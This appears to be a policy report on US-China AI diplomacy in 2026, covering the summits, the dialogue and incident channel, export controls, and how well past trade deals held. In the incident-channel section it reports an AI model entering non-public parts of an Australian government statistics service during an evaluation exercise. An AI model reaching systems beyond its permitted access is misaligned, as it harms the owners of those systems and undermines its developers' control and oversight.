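Bessent also believes the American lead makes talks possible. He doubted that the talks would be the same if China had a similar lead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The American AI company Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules, and that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese competitors, though this does not make its argument wrong.

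Trump's chip sales probably used up less leverage than critics feared. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticised the H200 deal for gaining little, but said it would probably not fundamentally affect China's computing power. Chinese companies then bought few of the chips. The sales may have mattered more as a signal. *Back to the Future*, from the economic research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the H20 reversal partly to Trump's transactional approach and partly to China's coercive power, including its control of critical minerals. If pressure over minerals produced a concession on chips once, China had reason to try it again.

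A more serious problem with McGuire's remedy is that a wider AI gap could make Beijing less willing to accept limits. McGuire cites China's long refusal to negotiate nuclear arms control as evidence that it will resist limits on AI, but China's arsenal has been far smaller than America's during that time. Kimmel reads the same history as a country racing for parity because it does not want to negotiate from behind. McGuire could answer that China can build more missiles with its own resources but cannot yet make enough advanced chips. Even then, pressure would have to produce an agreement before China could make enough of them.

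China may be closer to the US than McGuire's figures suggest. In October 2026, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A percentage gap on a benchmark does not convert neatly into months. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, because Anthropic had kept Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, from general release. Brundage and Werner think controls slow China down but cannot stop it from eventually building very powerful AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacks the idea that transformative AI will arrive in two years, an assumption that makes a temporary lead seem decisive.

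It is also unclear why an American president with a two-year lead would accept limits on American companies. The best answer is safety, since a government with a comfortable lead has time to delay a dangerous model, while governments in a close race may avoid regulation "for fear of falling behind", as Domino Theory puts it. But a president could also treat the lead as a reason to reject any constraint, and Trump has often described AI as a race to win.

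Maximum pressure also invites retaliation. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo calls escalating to de-escalate a "dead end" that causes collateral damage without creating stable leverage. The exchange of controls in autumn 2025 supports his view. Domino Theory reports concerns that tighter controls could antagonise China and endanger the safety dialogue.

The data-centre rule of November 2026 suggests that the dialogue is not quite so fragile. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). But the rule was much milder than the campaign McGuire wants, so Triolo may still be right about that campaign.

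### The case that deal-making matters little

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, most of the fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, who contributed to a joint article expected little from the summit (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety*). Kevin Allison saw "no realistic path" to an AI agreement, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing's main concern is to protect the Communist Party. At best he expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, which is close to what the summit produced.

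These analysts think the rivalry between the two countries matters more than how their leaders get along, and that a friendlier or more hostile president would face the same obstacle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

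Some Chinese scholars also stress the rivalry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She thinks shared guardrails could break the pattern, but only on narrow subjects and on equal terms. She says China would not accept being "folded passively" into standards that the United States had set alone. Her concern has some basis, since Bessent has said he wants to put "U.S. values" into AI models and then spread them around the world. Cai is more hopeful than Allison, but her explanation would apply under almost any pair of leaders.

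Domestic politics would also constrain a friendly relationship. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he has dismissed calls to slow development. Xi wants AI to strengthen the Chinese economy and the party's control. Either leader can make a tariff deal without changing his goal for AI, but a serious limit on AI development might require him to give up part of it.

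Checking compliance is another obstacle. McGuire thinks the two countries currently could not verify any agreement that limited Chinese AI. At the Brookings event, James Lewis, a former negotiator with China, cited a China Daily report that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate the feasibility and value of 12 possible subjects for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject.

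The survey was small, and its respondents were people Kimmel mostly knew professionally. "Feasible" meant that talks could make meaningful progress, a much lower standard than a binding rule. Still, the group with experience of official negotiations was more pessimistic. Its doubts draw on experience under Obama, Trump and Biden, so they don't depend on one president's style.

Accidents might change governments' incentives more than diplomacy can. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict access, then grew worried that such systems could leave China's telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Singer points to another change since 2024, China's growing investment in safety research. Shanghai AI Lab,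 for example, now runs its own tests for extreme risks. These changes could explain the return to official talks even if Trump's relationship with Xi contributed little.

McGuire compares the situation with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within a year of the crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He says their earlier nuclear negotiations had produced no substantive results. That is slightly too strong, since both had signed the 1959 treaty that bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but the crisis clearly gave the leaders new urgency.

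That history is also the best argument against the idea that diplomacy matters little. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so when the leaders wanted one, experienced officials and draft texts were ready. A serious AI accident might create a similar demand for a rule, but governments with no established contacts could spend the crucial weeks accusing each other. Xiao warns that either country might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. Regular talks between officials could therefore matter a great deal after an accident, even if they had not yet produced a rule.

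Emily Otto, another contributor to the Center for European Policy Analysis article, disagrees with her colleagues' pessimism. She thinks both governments have an interest in keeping control of AI and would frantically try to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. But she proposes that the United States lead by example and ban its own AI companies from fully automating their research, a step it could begin without a bargain between Trump and Xi.

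### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how deal-making could both help and hurt. A lasting, binding rule requires four steps: AI risk reaches the leaders' agenda, the two sides agree on a text, the text is binding, and it lasts. The chance of getting such a rule is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The numbers here are illustrative.

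| Step | Distant relationship | Deal-making relationship |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk reaches the agenda | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The two sides agree on a text | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The text is binding | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The rule lasts | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a lasting binding rule | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Deal-making roughly triples the chance of an agreed text, from 9% to 28%, but it cuts the chance that such a text is both binding and lasting from 10% to 4%. The overall chance of a binding and lasting agreement therefore rises by only about a quarter, from roughly 0.9% to 1.1%.

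Small changes can reverse the comparison. If deal-making left the chance of a binding text at 0.2, the final figure would be 2.2%, more than twice that of the distant relationship. If it lowered that chance below about 0.08, the final figure would be lower than that of the distant relationship.

AI risk is now on the agenda, so the first chance becomes 1 in both columns. The chance of completing the remaining steps is then 1.6% for the deal-making relationship and 3% for the distant one. With these numbers, deal-making helps to start the conversation but lowers the chance of completing the steps that follow.

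The example also shows why someone might think the relationship matters little. Suppose a serious accident raised the chance of a binding text from 0.1 to 0.4 and changed nothing else. The chance of a lasting rule under deal-making would rise from 1.1% to 4.5%, much more than the difference between the two columns.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on whether bargaining between Trump and Xi yields commitments on AI risk or mainly purchases, licences and more talks. They also differ on whether any commitments would last once the immediate benefits fade or one of the two leaves office, and on whether the two governments could make a commitment on AI legally binding and check each other's compliance.

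## Whether bargaining led to commitments on AI risk: the summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. A member of Trump's cabinet also reported an understanding on military AI. This is much more than the leaders produced in 2025, but none of it obliges either country to limit or test an AI system.

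The outcomes differ in strength. The weakest is a leader's remark or a promise to discuss something. Next is an agreed way of communicating, such as a regular meeting or an alert line. A political commitment, such as the Lima statement of 2024, is stronger but has no legal force. The strongest is a binding rule.

### Beijing, 13–15 May

Trump's visit was the first by an American president since his own in November 2017, according to Fudan University. He spoke of possible "guardrails" for AI, but the two governments signed nothing on the subject.

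China confirmed the result four days after Trump left. In reply to a question, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing AI and improving its governance for the good of humanity, but named no specific risk, date or lead official.

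Biden and Xi had agreed to much the same thing at Woodside in 2023, so the Beijing summit mostly restored a lapsed channel. Some observers had hoped for more. In the DigiChina collection, Lizzi Lee described discussion of a "best practices" protocol that could cover misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks, and crisis communication. In September, the two sides agreed on an arrangement only for crisis communication.

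Preparations for the dialogue took most of the summer. Reuters first reported the plans on 21 July, according to Asia Times. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington.

### Washington, 24–25 September

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces the post alongside Bloomberg's report that Trump expected no steps towards guardrails.

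At the White House that day, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The newspaper called it the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The two positions may have been closer than they sounded. Xi did not propose a limit on any model, company or use of AI, and a government can endorse human control of AI while its developers build the most powerful systems they can. If Trump meant only that China was not asking for new restrictions, he may have been right.

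The White House published its *Fact Sheet* late on 25 September, and China released its list of outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
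| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alert line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name of the technology, the passages are nearly identical. Officials almost certainly negotiated them together, which makes them much better evidence of agreement than two separate summaries of a conversation. Both governments also wrote that addressing "risks" was a purpose of the talks, an improvement on Woodside, where only the American account mentioned AI risk.

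The difference over what to call the technology is odder. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence". China's text, published hours later, uses "AI". Xi may have agreed to the term out of courtesy when speaking with Trump, or the White House may have overstated a polite reply.

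Readers may not take the two terms to mean the same thing, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. If officials ever make these texts legally binding, they will have to settle whether an "SI incident" can involve an ordinary chatbot.

The reference to a "next" exchange suggests that both governments counted the previous weekend's talks as the first. "By November" allows an earlier meeting than "in November" does, but with either wording the latest date is the end of November.

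The trade terms were far more precise than the AI passages, which contain no numbers, no definition of an incident and no named office. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to the White House statement described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Anyone with customs data will be able to check whether it does.

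Both governments then played down what they had agreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His statement leaves room for a deal between two governments, but it suggests that at least one senior official would resist anything like an international regulator.

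In Beijing, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had changed its position. According to Sputnik, the reporter said China had long favoured broad multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines, while the new arrangement looked like the narrower American approach of safety talks and alerts. Guo did not answer directly, but repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to use the dialogue with Washington.

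The reporter had a point. China had just founded WAICO, and its agreement with Washington contains nothing about access to technology or help for developing countries, which China usually emphasizes. Beijing probably accepted the narrower arrangement because it gave up little and could continue its broader campaign.

Xinhua reported that Guo also called the dialogue a proper part of the "constructive" relationship that the two leaders were building. That gives the dialogue political backing while relations are good. It could also make the dialogue one of the first talks China suspends in a quarrel over Taiwan, since China has often suspended talks before.

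### How the incident channel is meant to work

Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel. Either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He had pushed for the channel at the talks before the summit, where the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, as Stan reported. The published texts refer only to "incidents".

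As an alert system, the channel needs a definition of an emergency, because officials far below the president have to decide quickly whether an event counts. According to Berkowitz, some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was simpler. It carried whatever the two leaders chose to send, so nobody had to define an emergency in advance.

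In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes.

If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had a clear case to report under a channel that covered models acting outside their developers' control, but nothing to report under one that covered only serious damage. If Chinese security officials had found the intrusion first, they would have seen an American system inside a government network and might reasonably have suspected espionage.

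The alert would also have depended on what the US government knew. Australia's government learned of the breach only in September, about three months after it happened. A government cannot promptly warn another about an incident that a company has not yet reported, so the channel will depend on prompt reporting inside each country.

Neither government has announced who will staff the line. The choice matters because a Treasury official, a cyber-defence analyst and a military duty officer would probably read the same message differently. Someone would also have to be on duty at night and able to reach people who understand the model and people who can decide on a response.

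It is also unclear what should happen after an alert. The receiving government might want the model's name, the networks it reached and some evidence that it had stopped. The sender might refuse, since those details could reveal a secret capability or a weakness in its systems. Nothing published requires a reply or calls for the receiving government to delay retaliation while the sender investigates.

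Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes, which cites his article, also quotes Kyle Chan's suggestion that cooperation begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would be a sensible way to test the line before anyone needed it.

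Bessent's description covers incidents involving a country's own models, but it is unclear how it would apply to open-source models, which anyone can download. A criminal in a third country could carry out a cyberattack by running a Chinese open-source model on rented American chips. Beijing might not know about the attack, and might not accept responsibility for reporting it. Washington might think Beijing should report it, because Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

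The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News. This military line is separate from the AI channel, so if an AI system interfered with a warship or a satellite, officials would need to know which one to use, and American and Chinese officials might choose differently.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

The leaders met again during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

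BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the guardrails remark to an NBC interview with Trump. It reports that Trump said the two men had talked about SI, were both strongly interested in it and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that they "didn't get into the definition". The headline therefore goes further than Trump's remarks, which describe a shared attitude to unspecified rules.

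Trump's exact words about guardrails are also uncertain. The article by BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, converts dollar amounts into yen, which suggests that his words may have been translated into Japanese and back. Its version of his speech that day has him opposing "strong regulations" on SI, whereas Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which is similar in meaning but worded differently.

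Trump also gave Fox News a live interview from Shenzhen, which the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted. It seems to have aired on the evening of 18 November in the United States, which was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen. The leaders did not meet until that afternoon, so he is unlikely to have described the result in this interview.

Bessent made the military claim on CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington. He said humans should always be involved in military decisions and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said instead that no major military operation should be *launched* without human involvement.

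A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing its next target, while a rule about launching major operations would not, as long as a commander had ordered the mission. Generals and political leaders already order major operations, so the narrower rule probably wouldn't require either military to change anything soon. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in some sense.

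Even so, Bessent's version goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. If China confirmed it, the two countries would have a shared principle on conventional war as well.

China's readout confirms neither claim and does not mention guardrails or military AI. In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The principle is broad enough to include weapons, but the text presents it as Xi's own view. The text lists the points both sides agreed on separately, and the main one is an action plan for the relationship, with no mention of AI.

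This omission is somewhat stronger evidence than most, because an agreement on military AI would have suited China's public message. China had already published a statement with Biden on human control of nuclear decisions, and Xi had just spoken publicly about human control of AI. Beijing may have thought the conversation less conclusive than Bessent did, or it may not have wanted to publicise a limit on its armed forces.

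Bessent also had a reason to emphasise the broad understanding on AI, since it gave him something to report. He called it one of the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, while on trade he reported a "robust discussion" without giving specifics. American officials had said beforehand not to expect agreements from the Board of Trade.

According to the Chinese text, Trump instead wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", which puts AI beside two things the United States wants to sell. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), keeps Xi's sentence on AI safety but omits Trump's on cooperation, so foreign readers see only Xi discussing AI.

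Still, China's language had changed since Busan a year earlier, when Xi only listed AI among areas for joint work. In Shenzhen he gave AI its own sentence, about safety risks and human control. The sentence did not commit China to anything specific, but Xi had now raised AI risk with Trump directly, and his government chose to publish the remark.

### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reported.

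A week earlier, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) took him to mean that American officials would hold consultations on AI around the summit.

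They may have done so, and the two governments may count those conversations as the November exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a session by early December, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. A quiet meeting is possible, although both governments publicised the much less formal talks in September.

A delay to the session would be a reason for some concern, because the second round of talks agreed in 2024 never took place under Biden. But it would not prove the dialogue had failed, since the Geneva meeting of 2024 took place six months after Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks at Woodside.

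Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of their time, because they still have to complete tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce, according to AsiaOne. The United States has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan notes, so a joint G20 text is unlikely to contain much on AI risk. The two leaders could still confirm the military understanding bilaterally, or announce who will run the incident channel.

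### How strong each outcome is

| Outcome | Who has confirmed it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: a promise of government talks on AI | China's Foreign Ministry, and both governments by holding talks in September | Talk |
| Washington: the AI dialogue | Both governments, in nearly identical words | Procedure |
| Washington: the AI incident channel | Both governments, in nearly identical words | Procedure, with no public sign yet that it is operating |
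| Washington and Shenzhen: AI should stay under human control | Xi | Talk |
| Shenzhen: "minimum guardrails" | Trump | Talk |
| Shenzhen: humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent | A political commitment if China confirms it; talk until then |

The military item is the hardest to grade. A cabinet secretary who had travelled with the president described a specific agreement, which is more than a leader's passing remark. But so far only one government has described this understanding, and the Lima statement counts as a political commitment because both governments published it.

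The incident channel could become a binding rule without restricting AI development. The two governments would have to define an incident and accept a legal duty to report it. The United States and China both accepted a similar duty when they joined the convention drawn up after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It requires governments to notify affected countries of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and it lists the information they must send. What the two governments agreed in September has no comparable definition, list or duty.

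### Why AI risk reached the agenda in 2026

Personal rapport is the simplest explanation, and it has some merit. ABC News reported that Trump was "remarkably warm" to Xi in Washington, despite the previous year's trade war. A president who distrusted Xi would have been less likely to approve a direct line for reporting American failures.

But the leaders were already friendly at Busan in 2025, and neither side's account of that meeting mentions AI risk. Biden and Xi had a cooler relationship and still agreed on AI talks in 2023, so good relations were neither sufficient nor necessary for agreement on AI. Trump's post on the morning of the Washington summit also suggests that he was not the one pushing for something new on AI.

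Advances in AI fit the timing better. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, and Trump flew to Beijing the next month. In the DigiChina collection, Lee attributes the momentum before the summit "at least partly" to Mythos, and Paul Triolo writes that the release increased concern in both capitals about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

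The 2023 talks followed a similar sequence. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and governments including China's signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. These are only two cases, but in both, a striking advance in AI came before the leaders discussed it.

The AI incidents of mid-2026 came too late to explain the agreement in Beijing. The Medicare breach also cannot explain the plans for a dialogue that Reuters reported in July, because even the Australian government did not yet know about the breach.

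The incidents and the public alarm better explain the incident channel. It emerged in September, after what ChinaTechNews describes as weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. An alert line was convenient for Trump, who opposed curbs, because it let him do something about AI accidents without restricting any American company.

According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Bessent has said nearly the opposite, that China takes the talks seriously because the United States is ahead. Each explanation makes the speaker's own country look stronger, so neither deserves much weight without other evidence. Mythos gave both governments a reason to talk regardless of who was ahead, because Chinese networks had weaknesses it could find and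 American officials could expect Chinese developers to build something similar.

Deal-making still mattered because it set the timetable. The two leaders had agreed to exchange visits as relations improved after Busan, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. When the model alarmed officials in both countries, a summit was already weeks away. If the same news had come in April 2025, when tariffs were passing 100%, it would more likely have led to accusations than to talks.

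The trade negotiations also provided a channel for discussing AI. Bessent was already meeting Chinese officials regularly, and in his speech of 10 November he discussed AI testing after trade boards and tariff cuts. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's side of the trade talks, sat in on the Shenzhen meeting. But many of the same people had negotiated throughout 2025 with no public sign that they discussed AI risk, so the trade channel made agreement easier but doesn't explain why AI risk came up.

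Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September arrangements looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That process has barely begun for AI, because the dialogue still depends heavily on officials who mainly handle trade. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the leaders let it lapse, Bessent and his Chinese counterparts would have to keep the AI talks going while their governments restored export controls against each other.

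## Whether deals between the two leaders last

Trump and Xi's 2026 promises on AI are too new and too vague to test, but their trade deals included numbers and dates that can be checked. Under both the Phase One agreement of 2020 and the Busan truce of 2025, the two governments mostly kept their promises to hold back tariffs and similar measures. China kept its promises to buy or supply goods less consistently, with its soybean purchases after Busan the main exception.

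This record may be a poor guide to whether a limit on AI development would last. Such a limit would also be a promise to hold back, but breaking it would be easier to hide. A government has to publish a tariff to collect it, whereas a company could train a forbidden AI model without telling anyone.

### Phase One and the missing $200 billion

Trump signed the Phase One agreement in January 2020 with Liu He, then China's vice-premier, after a year and a half of rising tariffs. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over the next two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. American exports of the covered goods and services came to $288.8 billion, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank (The Jakarta Post, 2022).

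China bought 57% of what it had promised. Economist Chad Bown calculated this from US Commerce Department data, according to ABC17 News' *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump*. He compared actual exports with the 2017 amount plus the promised increase. Two more years at the 2017 rate would have come to about $302 billion. China bought roughly $14 billion less than that, which is why Bown concluded that it had bought "none of the additional $200 billion".

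By either country's data, China fell well short of its target for goods in the first eight months of 2021. It had reached 69% of the target on Chinese import figures and 62% on American export figures, the South China Morning Post reported.

The 2020 result was more than 40% below target, and the institute blamed the pandemic for only part of the shortfall, according to Fortune (2021). The pandemic kept Chinese tourists at home, for example, and their spending in the United States counts as an American export. FreightWaves' *Grading Trump’s China trade deal* reports that Bown also considered the goals unrealistic. Aircraft sales were already in trouble because China had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. Farm goods did better, reaching 83% of the commitment, as Mullen noted in the *South China Morning Post*.

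Phase One was a signed, legally binding agreement, but this did little to secure the promised purchases. Washington's main remedy was to raise tariffs again, which could have ended the agreement. US officials later admitted that they had little leverage, according to Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement*. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* records that Trump ordered a review of China's compliance on 20 January 2025, more than three years after the purchasing period ended.

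The tariff truce in the same agreement worked better. The trade war stopped escalating, although both countries kept most of their existing tariffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022).

### ZTE: a penalty becomes a concession

An agreement also weakens if a leader can bargain away the punishment for breaking it. In April 2018 Trump's Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a large Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE had violated a 2017 settlement over sanctions and then lied about it. The company could not make its products without American parts, and on 10 May it said it had suspended its main operations.

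Three days later Trump posted that he and Xi, who had spoken by phone on 8 May, were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because the ban had cost too many jobs in China. In a second post, Trump linked the decision to the trade deal he was negotiating and to his personal relationship with Xi. Kevin Wolf, the former official who had launched the case against ZTE, said he was "speechless", according to another Fortune report (2018).

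Trump reduced the penalty but did not cancel it. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow against future violations, according to Fortune's account of the settlement (2018). Trump also demanded new management, a new board and purchases of American parts, according to The Register's *Trump’s new ZTE tweet trumps old ZTE tweets* (2018). Marco Rubio, then a senator, said Congress would need to act. Seven years later, as secretary of state, he led the opposition to offering Xi a Blackwell chip.

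Trump seems to have got little from China in return. Chinese regulators restarted a stalled review of the American chip company Qualcomm's bid for its Dutch rival NXP, though Fortune could not establish whether this was connected. Beijing never approved the purchase, and Qualcomm gave up in July. By then the two countries had begun the tariff war that Phase One later paused.

Although ZTE's case involved a company's settlement with the US government rather than a promise by China, a rule on AI would also need penalties for companies that break it. If a president could waive those penalties without anyone else's approval, a Chinese AI company caught breaking the rule could ask Xi to raise its case with the White House, and an American company could lobby the White House directly.

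### The Busan truce after 13 months

The table shows where the main Busan promises stood in early December 2026.

| Promise | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China: buy 12 million tons of US soybeans by the end of 2025 | Bessent said in January 2026 that China had bought them | Kept, apparently a few weeks late |
| China: buy 25 million tons in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Purchases were close to the 2026 total by mid-November | On course for 2026 |
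| China: issue general licences for rare earths | US officials say supplies are well below what China promised | Disputed |
| China: suspend its October 2025 export controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Kept and extended |
| China: stop or control shipments of fentanyl chemicals | New licence rules since November 2025 | Formal step taken; effect unclear |
| US: cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points | Cut in November 2025; courts later rejected the whole tariff | Kept, then overtaken |
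| Both: suspend special port fees | Suspended for another two months | Kept and extended |
| US: suspend the affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Kept and extended |

China has largely kept its soybean promise, but much of the buying came late in the year. By 10 September it had bought nearly half of the 25 million tons, according to China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026). Purchases picked up just before Xi's visit to Washington, probably partly for political reasons. Stocks in Brazil, China's main supplier, were also running low, which gave Chinese buyers a commercial reason to buy American beans.

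An order does not guarantee delivery, however. American soybean exports to China fell by a third, to 14.5 million tons, in the fiscal year that ended in September, according to Good (2026), in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*. Shipments then recovered.

The two sides could also disagree about when the year ends. The White House promised 25 million tons "in each of" three calendar years, but the head of the US Soybean Export Council applied the figure to the marketing year that runs to August 2027 (Yin, 2026, *US soybean export council highlights China market's key role*). By either calendar, the promise was easier to keep than the Phase One target because 25 million tons would only bring trade back to about the level of 2024/25, when China bought 24.2 million.

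China has made poor progress on the $17 billion a year in farm purchases that the White House announced in May 2026, which are separate from its soybean purchases. Beijing never formally confirmed the figure, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the American text did not mention tariffs, while China's readout, published a day earlier, mentioned mutual tariff cuts. The United States is waiting for the purchases, and China said in November that further purchases depended on the tariff cuts, which the two governments still had not carried out.

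The dispute over rare earths is more serious. In September an American official told the *Financial Times* that China had delivered only two-thirds of the rare earths it had promised, according to Newtalk's *美官員嚴詞施壓北京落實釜山協議* (2026). Bessent complained to He Lifeng before that month's summit, but supplies did not improve. On 6 November Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China must carry out its Busan commitments immediately, as AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports.

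Outsiders cannot check the two-thirds figure, because the published terms promise general licences but give no quantity. The negotiators may have agreed on a quantity privately, or American officials may be comparing current supplies with earlier trade. China could issue every licence it promised and still keep supplies tight by approving individual buyers slowly.

Both governments acted quickly on fentanyl. On 10 November 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of 13 chemicals to North America, and the United States cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% the same day. The licences' effect on the supply of fentanyl is harder to judge, because traffickers can switch chemicals or ship them through other countries, and American overdose deaths had been falling since 2023.

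American courts then ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose such tariffs. China had been making concessions in exchange for tariff relief, and the rulings gave it more relief without further concessions. Trump's officials say they will replace the lost tariffs under Section 301, an American law against unfair foreign trade practices. China's tariff commission has said it is watching and may adjust its own tariffs in response, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). An AI agreement that rested only on a president's emergency powers could also be struck down in court.

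The suspensions have been the most reliable part of the truce. On 9 November China extended its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on American goods to 10 January 2027 but kept a 10% tariff in force, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). It also extended its suspension of measures against 11 American firms on its "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that China's suspended ban on selling gallium and two other minerals to the United States, which could return on 28 January, also covers superhard materials used in industrial cutting and grinding.

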